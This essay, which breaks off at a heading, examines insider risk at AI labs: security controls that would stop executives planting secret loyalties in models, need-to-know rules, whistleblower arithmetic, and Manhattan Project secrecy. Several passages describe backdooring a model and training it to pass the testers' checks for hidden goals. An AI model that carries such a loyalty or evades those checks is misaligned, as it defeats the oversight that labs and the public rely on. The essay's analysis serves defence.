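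Much of Forethought's list will nevertheless look familiar to a security engineer. It includes having several people review all the code that goes into developing a model, strictly controlling who can alter the weights, and separating duties, which means dividing a process so that no one person can complete it alone. For example, one team would write the rules for how the model should behave, a second would write the general software that turns such rules into training examples, a third would produce the examples, and a fourth would run the training. Someone confined to one team would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty. Forethought wants different groups of people to control these stages even after AI can do all the work.

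Another of its proposals, which requires few resources, is for the lab to compute a fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends and store it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the weights, so anyone who holds it and can check the weights can later confirm that nobody has tampered with them since training. This check does not reveal a loyalty that someone planted during training.

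Models without safeguards are harder to deal with. Forethought suggests that labs avoid making them, require several people's permission for them, or put them behind interfaces that record every use. But researchers constantly fine-tune models (train them a little further for some purpose), and any fine-tuning run could remove the safeguards. Forethought says this problem needs more research. The SL5 draft happens to address part of it. Fine-tuning a covered model would take place in an enclave and run only signed code, so the lab would at least know who had approved the code.

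| Control in the SL5 draft | Effect on a chief executive who appoints the custodians | What would have to be added |
|---|---|---|
| Dual authorization | He needs at least one accomplice | An approver he cannot dismiss; two approvals for sensitive uses of the model as well as for copying it |
| Signed code in enclaves | He needs accomplices to alter training | Signers from separate teams; fingerprints of the weights in several hands |
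| Bandwidth limit | He cannot quietly copy the weights over the network, but can use the model freely | Two approvals to raise the limit |
| Tamper-evident logs of what the chips run | He cannot easily hide which code ran | Records of who used the model and for what, with readers outside his chain of command |
| Staff levels and monitoring | The company watches his subordinates for him | The same checks for executives, and a safe way for custodians to report them |
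| Accreditation by the company | He appoints the assessor | An outside assessor |
| Air gap and shielded rooms | They barely hinder him and keep most witnesses out | Access for people whose job is to check on him |

Dual authorization, signed code and tamper-evident logs already serve both aims, and so does the bandwidth limit, though only for copying. The most urgent addition is a rule on how these rules can be changed. If a lab requires two signatures to copy the weights, but the chief executive alone can change which actions need two signatures, the requirement binds everyone except the chief executive. The same problem arises if the chief executive alone can change the list of covered models or appoint custodians.

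An approver whom the chief executive cannot dismiss is one more person for a spy to bribe, but would be of little use to a thief. The approver can only withhold consent, and the thief would still need everyone else to agree. A hostile state could bribe the approver to delay the lab's work, but it could also bribe an engineer to do that. People who read the logs are a greater risk because they learn what the logs contain, and a lab would have good reason to vet them as carefully as its custodians.

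A lab could also test how well its rules bind its leaders. Nevo proposes that government specialists attack important AI systems every quarter, partly with an insider's credentials, to see whether the defences stop a rogue employee. Forethought describes a similar exercise in which a team tries to access a model without safeguards or to plant a secret loyalty. The obvious extension is to give the testers the chief executive's credentials and authority to give orders, and see how far they get before anyone objects. Nevo also wants to harden every interface to the weights against "unilateral modification", which, taken literally, includes modification by a chief executive.

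None of this would stop a leader with enough support from dismantling the controls, as Forethought concedes about its own proposals. But it argues that controls are harder to remove once a lab has established them and everyone understands their purpose. It also argues that leaders may never consider seizing power if no easy opportunity comes up, which seems plausible for someone who drifts into abuse but much less so for someone who has planned it for years.

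### What it costs

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart, one of the drafters, said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of American insider programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI labs. Government clearances take too long, many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She left open whether a lab could keep serving a model under SL5 or would have to close it off completely.

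The draft bars enclaves from connecting directly to one another, so a lab might no longer be able to train one model across several sites. The draft's speculative alternative is to carry each day's updates between sites on physical drives. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. Nobody yet knows how much slower researchers would work behind an air gap. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists measuring this slowdown among the task force's projects, along with a prototype data centre that the task force plans to build with the labs in 2026.

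From SenL-3 upward, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they would also have to give notice when they travel, and custodians would face restrictions even after leaving the company. The draft leaves open how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow. These obligations make sense against a foreign service looking for recruits, but they also make the best-informed employees easier to intimidate. The draft specifies no protected channel for a custodian who wants to report a superior.

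Binding executives would slow the lab further, since every extra approval takes time. The NIST text on dual authorization warns about emergencies that require immediate action to protect the public, so a lab would need a way to shut a model down without a second signature. Forethought adds that detailed logs create a legal risk because a court can demand them as evidence. A company's lawyers will see that risk as a drawback, but it is also one reason an executive might hesitate to misuse the lab's models.

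## Need-to-know rules and who sees the whole picture

A need-to-know rule limits what people may learn about a model, whereas most of the SL5 draft limits what they can do with it. A lab can introduce such a rule quickly because it requires no new buildings or chips. Thiergart warned that extreme compartmentalization would reduce labs' productivity too much. OpenAI tried a strict need-to-know rule in 2024 and soon loosened it.

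### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun "information tenting" the summer before. Each tent covers one project. Managers "read in" the people who will work on it, and everyone else is excluded. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that this applies to senior staff on other projects too.

The best-known tent covered o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* says that people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who had access. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that this rule applied in shared parts of the office. An engineer therefore had to check that a colleague was in the tent before mentioning o1 over lunch.

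The tent also restricted access to the project's code and data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) quotes an unnamed person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing". The same person said that over time OpenAI gave more people access to the information they needed, but not to other information. The looser rule presumably made it easier for people to do their jobs. It probably did much less for oversight, because a need-to-know rule defines need by a person's task, and hardly anyone at a lab is assigned to ask what the chief executive is doing with the model.

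The Financial Times's sources said that the clampdown sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, though OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific incident. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tenting would do little to prevent that, since a company can collect ChatGPT's answers through ordinary accounts. It would be more useful against an employee like Linwei Ding, the convicted Google engineer, who would have found fewer files to copy.

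It is hard to say how much of OpenAI the tents hid from its own staff. Calvin French-Owen, who left in 2025, described information split among Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. Yet Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution* reports that the press regularly broke news that OpenAI had not announced internally, so some employees must have learned it from the press. The open monorepo that Reuters's sources described suggests less internal secrecy. OpenAI probably had strict tents around a few projects and loose rules elsewhere.

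In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Buck and Anders think that labs in general have "some compartmentalization", but that a technical employee's knowledge is still closer to the chief executive's than to a well-connected outside researcher's. This is a rough guess, though it comes from people who talk to lab staff all the time. If it is about right, ordinary engineers know a good deal about what their labs are doing.

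### The arithmetic of twenty compartments

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff in 20 equal compartments, and only ten leaders see the whole project. The compartments reduce what a spy among the staff can see from the whole project to 5% of it. OpenAI once had about 1,000 people, but it grew to 3,000 in about a year (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*).

The compartments improve security because, to get the rest, her employers must recruit one of the ten leaders or place a spy in each of the other 19 compartments. If the lab has a 10% chance of catching each spy, the chance that all twenty escape is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

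Suppose the leaders misuse the model in a way that only someone who sees the whole project would recognise, and each such person has an independent 1% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that one person doesn't report it is 0.99, so the chance that none of *n* people report it is 0.99 to the power *n*. The same formula works for leaks, where the table assumes that each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of letting it slip.

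| People who know | Chance that someone reports an abuse | Chance that the secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

A shorter list of people always lowers both the chance of a leak and the chance that someone reports an abuse by the lab's leaders, but not at the same rate. Going from 1,000 people to 300 cuts the risk of a leak by more than half and still leaves a 95% chance of a report. Going from 100 people to ten lowers the risk of a leak by nine more percentage points but lowers the chance of a report by more than fifty. These percentages are invented, but whenever each person has only a small chance of reporting, removing people from a large group lowers the chance of a report much less than removing the same number from a small one.

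### What the independence assumption hides

People who work at the same lab often have similar confidentiality agreements, own shares in the company and believe it is doing good. Whatever keeps one of them quiet will probably keep many others quiet too.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that management has frightened everyone into silence, perhaps by firing the last person who complained, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but a group of 1,000 now produces a report only about half the time. A group of ten produces one 9% of the time, hardly less than before. Shared fear therefore removes much of the advantage of a large group. Once a few hundred people know what is happening, a lab can raise the chance of a report more by protecting those who speak up than by telling more people.

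Leaders and ordinary staff are also unlikely to have the same 1% chance of noticing and reporting. Leaders see more, so they might notice sooner, but they may owe their jobs to the chief executive or be part of the scheme. The ten leaders would each need a 63% chance to match 1,000 ordinary employees with a 1% chance each.

In a large group, some people may keep quiet because they assume somebody else has already complained. Others may find the courage to speak once they learn that a colleague shares their doubts. Tenting makes that harder to learn, because an engineer who can't mention a project at lunch can't find out whether anyone else is worried about it.

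The example overstates how well compartments hide abuse, because in it only the ten leaders can notice anything wrong. If an abuse happens entirely within one compartment, its 50 members can notice it, and there is a 39% chance that someone reports it. For instance, a team that prepares training examples might notice that many of them flatter the same politician. Compartments hide a plan best when each part looks innocent by itself. One team might be improving the model's persuasive writing while another collects public records on legislators, and neither would have any reason to object.

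### Dividing the work without hiding it

Separation of duties also splits work among teams, but it doesn't have to hide the work's purpose from them. In Forethought's example, separate teams write the model's rules, prepare the training examples and run the training. The lab could let every team read all of the work but change only its own part. Or it could add a need-to-know rule, so that each team sees only what it needs for its own step.

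Suppose the chief executive persuades the people who produce the training examples to slip in 5,000 that teach the model to favour him. If the teams can read one another's work, someone who helped write the rules may look through the data and find examples that match no rule. Under need-to-know, the rule writers never see the data, and the people who run the training have the data but not the rules. The chief executive needs the same accomplices either way, but under need-to-know far fewer other people could notice the added examples.

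If the teams can read each other's work, a spy in any one of them could learn about all of it. Training data is valuable too, and Buck and Anders note that even developers who publish their models' weights keep their mix of data secret. But the rule writers don't need to see all the data. If the 5,000 bad examples are among a million, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. The rule writers would see only a thousandth of the data, which is of little use to a thief. They would still have to recognise a bad example, though, and a clever plotter would write examples that look harmless individually.

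Forethought warns that two people could conspire, one writing malicious code and the other approving it. Hiding the code from everyone else would help them. Forethought suggests that when AI finds serious flaws in important software, several people could oversee the work so that nobody is the only one who knows about an important flaw.

Need-to-know rules normally restrict who may know something, but don't set a minimum number of people who must know it. A lab could add a minimum for every restricted project, for example by requiring that at least five people who do not report to the project's leader know its purpose and can see who uses the results. This would add little to the risk of a leak and would prevent the leader from being the only person who sees the whole picture.

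### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a lab close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) to tell very few people what it has. He argued this in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, which is a stricter definition than Aschenbrenner's.

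Kokotajlo guessed that labs typically told the public about a new capability three to nine months after they had it. He expected leaders to lengthen this delay once AI could do much of their research, because publicity might cause a backlash, spur competitors or get the project shut down. The secret would also be easier to keep, because automated research needs fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Google's Dragonfly and Maven, which employees found out about and protested against.

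Only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would then know what the newest systems could do. A few dozen people would have to work out whether those systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials from the executive branch would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. This group would also decide what the AI could be used for. Kokotajlo's examples include whether the company's lawyers may use it to defeat lawsuits and whether the security team may use it to identify employees who are leaking.

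He thinks that even leaders with bad motives would bring in the president. If they didn't, an employee could go to the White House, which might stop the project. But if they had already asked the president to help keep the technology from China, his first thought about such an employee would be "Traitor!" This is another way the independence assumption could fail, because a single conversation between a chief executive and a president could make every later report useless, no matter how many employees came forward. The prediction is speculative, but it doesn't require a corrupt president, since one who sincerely feared Chinese spies might react the same way.

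Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI that the small group wrongly believes to be safe. If the AI is actually safe, the group has enormous power. He says abuse could begin when the leaders worry that they will stand trial for earlier reckless decisions if they give up power, and ask the AI how to avoid a trial. This seems more believable than a coup planned from the start, because it only requires leaders who want to avoid prosecution.

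He used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race to build AGI, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to seize power. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what the labs are doing even if the American public does not, much as Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb project while it was hidden from Congress.

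He had also thought of openness too simplistically, as a scale from publishing the weights to developing in secret. He now wants the weights kept secret, but he wants the public to know what the systems can do and scientists to be able to study them and criticise the lab's safety arguments. He had hoped that well-meaning people would get to AGI first, but he came to think that even they would be tempted to abuse their power. He says he is not confident in any of this.

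Kokotajlo's argument for openness is weakest on China. If spies will learn everything anyway, secrecy mainly keeps the public ignorant, and disclosure does little harm. But SL5 is meant to stop those spies. If a lab reached it, a foreign government might learn something new from each disclosure. As security improves, the argument for openness therefore gets weaker, while the risk of a few people holding all the knowledge gets worse.

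The delays have not grown steadily longer since he wrote. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, according to Buck and Anders, and finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release. By 2026, they thought, competition had pushed companies to release most models soon after finishing them. Even for the restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic published test results a month after it began using the model internally. Buck and Anders estimate that an outside safety researcher would gain about as much from working inside a lab as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. *Model access for third parties*, a post from July 2026, makes a slightly less optimistic forecast that public models will lag 3 to 6 months behind the best internal ones.

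Kokotajlo could still be right, because his prediction concerns a lab whose AI already does most of the research. Buck and Anders expect much the same at that point. A company with a clear lead would no longer need to release its models quickly, and the gossip outsiders rely on might stop. A two-month delay would also cover much more progress than it does now. If they are right, outsiders know what they do now largely because labs compete, and they could lose that knowledge when one lab wins.

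### What rivals learn

Readers who replied to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on the forum LessWrong disagreed that openness would have only small downsides. One argued that if a lab published its internal test results, gave researchers access to its unreleased models and let staff describe how the lab used them, American competitors would learn which research directions worked, could use the news to raise money, and could train on the models' answers.

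This objection has some support. Reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, the technique behind o1, turned out to be very important. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it. If this is true, secrecy protected a valuable method better than OpenAI realised. But they doubt that labs have many such secrets, since models with published weights are not far behind the best closed ones. They also say they often hear good gossip about one lab from friends at another.

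Another reader on LessWrong replied that a disclosure rule should be judged by what happens when every company has to follow it. Companies that are behind would catch up somewhat, which matters for safety mainly if the leader would otherwise have used its longer lead to be careful. The same reader thought that investors and people in the industry mostly know what is going on, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype because no credible source confirms it. That fits the gossip Buck and Anders describe, which reaches people with friends at other labs but seldom gives a legislator anything solid enough to act on.

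Another objection, raised by one reader, was that openness might not spread power. Whoever decides the AI's goals holds the power, and telling the president may simply transfer control to the president. This is partly right, since knowing about a decision doesn't give anyone a vote on it. But a court or legislature can't block something it has never heard of, and it has a better chance if it hears early, before the people in charge have grown too strong to stop.

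### Keeping tools from a plotter

Compartments can also obstruct a plotter. A researcher who wants to plant a secret loyalty in a model has to know how the testers look for hidden goals, so that he can train the model to pass their tests. He may also need help from other teams. In the lab with 20 compartments, he can approach 49 colleagues instead of 999, and he never learns the testers' methods. Those methods are worth hiding from all researchers, because honest ones rarely need them.

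A chief executive, by contrast, is one of the ten people who see everything. He can put people from different compartments in touch, though they have no way to find one another themselves. Access limits may also not apply to him, since Forethought expects that he could demand unmonitored use of the best models.

Forethought does propose one compartment that would keep executives out. It wants labs to give models with dangerous hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems. Inside the lab, this group should exclude executives and the staff who do the final stages of training, because both are well placed to plant a secret loyalty. The same reasoning supports keeping the testers' methods from executives. A chief executive needs to know whether a model passed, but almost never exactly how the testers tried to catch it. Need-to-know rules would restrain leaders as well as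 engineers if labs applied them equally strictly to both.

### Overseers instead of a thousand witnesses

A lab can also have people oversee its leaders without telling all 1,000 employees everything. Suppose ten people are assigned to watch how the leaders use the model, and each has an independent 30% chance of catching and reporting an abuse. The chance that at least one of them does so is 97%, about the same as if 355 ordinary employees each had a 1% chance. The ten people add only about 1% to the risk of a leak.

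This is the best answer to Kokotajlo's worry about numbers, but 30% is a high chance to assume for each overseer. The overseers would need good access, enough technical knowledge to understand what they saw, and protection from being fired by the chief executive. They would also have to be hard to silence all at once. If one threat or favour could silence all ten half of the time, the 97% would fall to 49%.

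Forethought's advice for facts that a lab can't publish would help with this. The lab would share them with a significant number of its own employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. A chief executive who had won over the president would still have to deal with the opposition. The drawback is that a foreign intelligence service would have more people to target, some of them in legislative offices with much weaker security than the lab's. It would therefore be sensible to tell the legislators what the model can do and who is using it, but not how the lab trained it, although auditors would need to see more.

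A California law, SB 53, already requires labs to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks from models they use internally, according to Buck and Anders. This gives people outside the company some knowledge of those risks, although the company writes the report.

Forethought is right to keep employees on its list, because they see things at work that nobody would put in a report. But a lab can't always tell them what a model does without revealing something about how it works. In o1's case, the fact that a model could get much better by reasoning for longer was very valuable to a competitor. Most facts about how leaders use a model wouldn't help a competitor in this way. For example, if OpenAI told all its staff that an executive had spent a month asking the newest model about a senator's finances, no rival could use that information to build a better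 model.

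## Manhattan Project secrecy and the decision to use the bomb

The Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, was one of the biggest tests of need-to-know rules. People who want more secrecy at AI labs cite it, as do people who want less. Historians have read enough of its files to say fairly precisely who knew about the bomb and when, but they still disagree about how much the president understood.

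### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, wanted each person to know only what their job required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the project enforced this. His regulations put employees in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials cut up the blueprints of the plants so that nobody could tell from one piece what the whole was for, and told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Workers at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, got a plausible but false account of what they were producing.

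Groves thought that this also sped up the work, because it stopped people from looking into problems that were not theirs. Many scientists thought it slowed the work down. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, after about a month. Leo Szilard, who had talked Fermi out of publishing his graphite result, told Congress after the war that compartments had kept the people who held two halves of an important idea about uranium from talking to each other. He said this had delayed the project by eighteen months, though nobody can check that figure.

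The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that the project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944. Turnover was so high that he estimates about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. According to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the employees knew before Hiroshima that they were building an atomic weapon. That would be about 1,250 people at the peak, or nearly 5,000 over the whole war.

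So many people worked on the Manhattan Project that if each had been even slightly likely to complain to an outsider, somebody almost certainly would have. Yet the serious objections stayed inside the project. Disclosure was a crime, and for most of the war the scientists believed they were racing Germany. By the Army's own count, it investigated more than 1,500 leaks (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, 2014), but it usually traced them to carelessness or ignorance.

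Los Alamos had looser rules. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, told Groves that technical progress required scientists from different specialisms to talk freely. In June 1943, Oppenheimer wrote a policy that Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes as a middle ground between the full exchange that most of the scientists preferred and Groves's compartments. It let the leaders of the research divisions discuss their problems and results at regular colloquia, which Groves accepted because they were needed to build the bomb.

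He was much stricter about what passed between laboratories. That same month, he agreed rules with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had built the first reactor. The two laboratories could exchange only information that would benefit the work at both, and only through named people. They could share nothing about military weapons or the timing of developments. Two years later, most of the organised protest against using the bomb came from Chicago, whose scientists were not supposed to know what the weapon was like or when it would be ready.

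### What Congress was allowed to know

Project leaders had a separate reason for hiding the bomb from Congress. Wellerstein explains that Congress could cut the project's funding or force a public debate, whereas the Germans probably couldn't stop the project even if they found out about it. Roosevelt had also demanded "absolute secrecy" when he authorised the project in March 1942.

In June 1943, Harry Truman's Senate committee on waste in the defence programme began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building its plutonium plant. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Groves had the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. The department also says that Truman did not know the project existed until he became president. This slightly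 overstates his ignorance, because in July 1943, just after agreeing not to investigate, he wrote to a friend that he had heard the plant was for a secret weapon that would make a terrific explosion.

By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year, too much to hide in the Army's engineering budget without help. Roosevelt told Stimson to brief the leaders of both parties.

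| Date | Who learned officially | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 1944 | Three House leaders: Rayburn, McCormack and Martin | The project's history and cost, the bomb's likely power and its place in the strategy |
| June 1944 | Four senators: Barkley, White, Thomas and Bridges | Much the same |
| 25 April 1945 | President Truman | The project's history and status, and the timetable for testing and use |
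| May 1945 | Five members of the House Appropriations Committee | What they could see in two days at Oak Ridge |
| 6 August 1945 | The public | That the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima |

The seven leaders promised their support and agreed to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose, so nearly everyone else in Congress voted for it on trust.

In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the appropriations committee, wrote to Stimson that he had heard of scientists selling the president on "breaking down the atom", and of a substance so powerful that a barrel of it would destroy Berlin. He threatened to oppose the budget and air the rumours in public. The under secretary of war, Patterson, went with Groves to see him and described the meeting in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Patterson told Engel that it had been indiscreet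 to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. He also said that he did not know the nature of the project himself. If that was true, he had defended its budget without knowing what the money was for, since two weeks earlier he had told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion and was most important to winning the war.

Patterson suggested showing Engel how much had been spent on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel gave up his objection on the House floor in return for a promised visit, and was one of the five who toured Oak Ridge in May. Through persistence he got further than Truman's committee had, but he still could not discuss any of it in public.

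### Truman and Moscow

As a senator, Truman had no official need to know about the bomb, and Roosevelt told him nothing about it after he became vice-president in January 1945. This was a choice, since Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that the previous vice-president, Henry Wallace, had sat on the small group that set policy for the bomb. Roosevelt died on 12 April. Stimson mentioned the bomb to Truman soon after Truman took office, then waited until 24 April to ask, in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), for a talk about "a highly secret matter". The next day, Stimson and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing.

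Soviet intelligence had details of the bomb's design before President Truman had a proper briefing. By February 1943, American investigators knew that it was getting information from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and by April 1944 they had found another Soviet agent with contacts at the Chicago laboratory. Its best sources were at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, had been helping the Soviet Union since 1941, when he worked in Britain, and he gave a courier an account of the Los Alamos work in February 1945. The National Counterintelligence Center wrongly dates his first report to June 1945. A younger physicist, Theodore Hall, had volunteered information in autumn 1944. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, when Truman told Stalin about a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin showed little surprise.

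Groves's security force listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) reports that it caught no spy at Los Alamos. An advocate of compartments could reply that Groves had relaxed them there, and that compartments between sites did limit what spies learned. Even Fuchs, who was at the centre of the design work, seems to have known little about how other sites produced plutonium. But a stricter rule inside Los Alamos would not have kept him from the parts of the bomb that he was helping to design.

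The secrecy worked much better against Congress than against Moscow, largely because legislators respected it. Truman, then a senator, stopped asking questions about the project when Secretary of War Stimson told him to. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed information about the bomb to the Soviets.

### How a few dozen people chose

A Target Committee of Army officers and project scientists began work in late April 1945. On 10 and 11 May it met in Oppenheimer's office and put Kyoto and Hiroshima at the top of its list of targets. The committee had no members from Congress or the cabinet. Stimson later removed Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the list over Groves's objections.

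Stimson also asked Truman to appoint a group to advise on using the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. He called it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to want a permanent body later. Stimson chaired it, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, represented Truman. The other members included officials from the navy and the State Department and three men who had organised American science for the war. Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, four physicists who had helped to lead the project, advised the committee as a scientific panel.

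The committee spent little time on whether to use the bomb. Some who were there on 31 May later remembered discussing a harmless demonstration over lunch. The next day the members agreed to recommend an attack without warning, and Byrnes told Truman at once. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* quotes the 21 June version of the recommendation, which calls for a "dual target", meaning a military installation or war plant near "homes or other buildings most susceptible to damage". Someone who heard a short summary could easily have remembered only the military part.

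Groves drafted the strike order, which went out on 25 July. It named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki, and allowed the air force to attack as soon after 3 August as the weather permitted.

### The protest from Chicago

By the spring of 1945, the Chicago scientists had finished most of their urgent work and had time to worry about its consequences. Szilard tried to see Truman in May, but the White House sent him to Byrnes, who was unmoved.

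James Franck, a German-born physicist, had joined the laboratory on the condition that he could give his views to a top official before the United States used the bomb. He led a committee of seven, including Szilard, that finished a report on 11 June. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust the United States and start an arms race, and it proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson. Compton left it with an aide and added a note pointing out that it did not mention the lives the bomb might save. Stimson's staff then asked the scientific panel about a demonstration. On 16 June its four members, including Compton, replied that they could propose none likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

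The Franck Report reached an official eleven days after the committee had made its recommendation. Everyone who assessed its main proposal had helped to build the bomb. There is no sign that Truman saw the report.

Szilard next wrote a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July, carried 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Szilard had also approached Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, for support. Teller refused in a letter and sent Oppenheimer a copy. Teller did not think it was his place to say how the military should use the weapon, but he wanted the government to lift the secrecy on the broad issues so that the public could understand what another war would mean.

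Compton had meanwhile arranged a poll of the Chicago scientists, held on 12 July. Of the 150 who answered, 23 wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way, 69 wanted a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender, and 39 wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. Another 16 wanted to demonstrate it publicly but not use it in the war, and three wanted to keep it secret and not use it. So 85% preferred something other than immediate full use. But a military demonstration in Japan could have meant dropping the bomb on a Japanese base, and Compton read the poll that way, which meant that 61% accepted using the bomb on Japan.

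Szilard gave Compton the petition on 19 July. Compton passed it, with the poll, to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, on 24 July. Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the strike order went out. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office while Truman was still in Europe. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report, says that Nichols had urged Groves to send the president papers that were addressed to him and opposed unrestricted use of the bomb, and that the president never received them.

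Because the subject was secret, the signatories could only send the petition up through the Army. They could not take it to a newspaper, or to Engel, who would probably have been glad to hear from them. A week's delay was therefore enough to block it, and Groves did not have to destroy it or punish anyone for signing it.

### Would more knowledge have changed the choice?

Some people who knew about the bomb and were senior enough to be heard also asked for restraint. They failed too, and ignorance can't explain why. According to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, General George Marshall, the head of the Army, wanted to give Japan adequate warning. Ralph Bard, the navy's member of the Interim Committee, wrote on 27 June that Japan should have two or three days' notice.

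Many historians think the bomb's use was close to a foregone conclusion. Barton Bernstein of Stanford has long argued that Truman inherited from Roosevelt's advisers the assumption that the United States would use the bomb once it had one, and saw no reason to question it. TIME's *Crossing the Moral Threshold* reports that Stimson and Groves were in no hurry to brief Truman because they knew the important choices had come earlier. A wider debate might have gone the same way. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup they approved of the bombings. The war was just ending, which must have raised approval, but it is hard to imagine Congress forbidding the bomb that summer with an invasion of Japan planned for November.

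A weakness of this argument is that the assumption may have gone unexamined because so few people could examine it. The project's leaders had originally wanted the bomb in case Germany got one first. By late 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), but the work continued. As the German danger faded, the idea of using the bomb to shock Japan became fixed among the leaders, according to Wellerstein in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*. A committee of outsiders would at least have asked why the purpose had changed.

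Wellerstein also thinks that Truman misunderstood what was about to happen. According to Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), his 2025 book argues that the president took no part in the decision to use the bomb and did not fully understand the one major decision he did make, which was to spare Kyoto. Truman discussed that decision with Stimson at Potsdam. In his journal for 25 July, Truman (1945) wrote that he had told Stimson to use the weapon so that "military objectives and soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". Wellerstein takes this literally, whereas historians have often read it as self-deception or as written for posterity. In an interview with Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, Wellerstein says that Truman learned only after the attack that Hiroshima was a city, and that nobody had warned him about the second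 bomb.

Wellerstein also told Thomas that he has seen no evidence from the time that Truman saw the strike order, although the Department of Energy says Truman approved it. Stimson and Marshall approved the order, and Wellerstein suspects they would not necessarily have thought Truman wanted or needed to see it. Stimson did ask Truman, in the *Stimson Memorandum to Truman* of 30 July, for a public statement to release after the attack, and Truman wrote back approving it.

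This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a missing document does not prove that a conversation never took place. Byrnes had also told Truman what the Interim Committee recommended. Wellerstein admits that he makes interpretive leaps and does not expect a final answer. A reviewer for the Society for U.S. Intellectual History found this part of his book rigorously argued.

The United States would probably have used the bomb in 1945 even if many more people had known about it. Secrecy is more likely to have affected the choice of target, the lack of a warning and the second attack. Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, so what he learned about the results seems to have mattered to him. If Wellerstein is right, Truman might have stopped the second bomb had he known about it. He was entitled to know everything by then, but his advisers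 still decided what to tell him.

The case that secrecy changed the outcome is stronger for the years before 1945. If Congress had known in 1943 how much this unproven weapon would cost, it might have refused to pay for it. The seven congressional leaders approved when they were told, but they heard only from the people asking for the money, and much of it had already been spent.

### What changed in 1946

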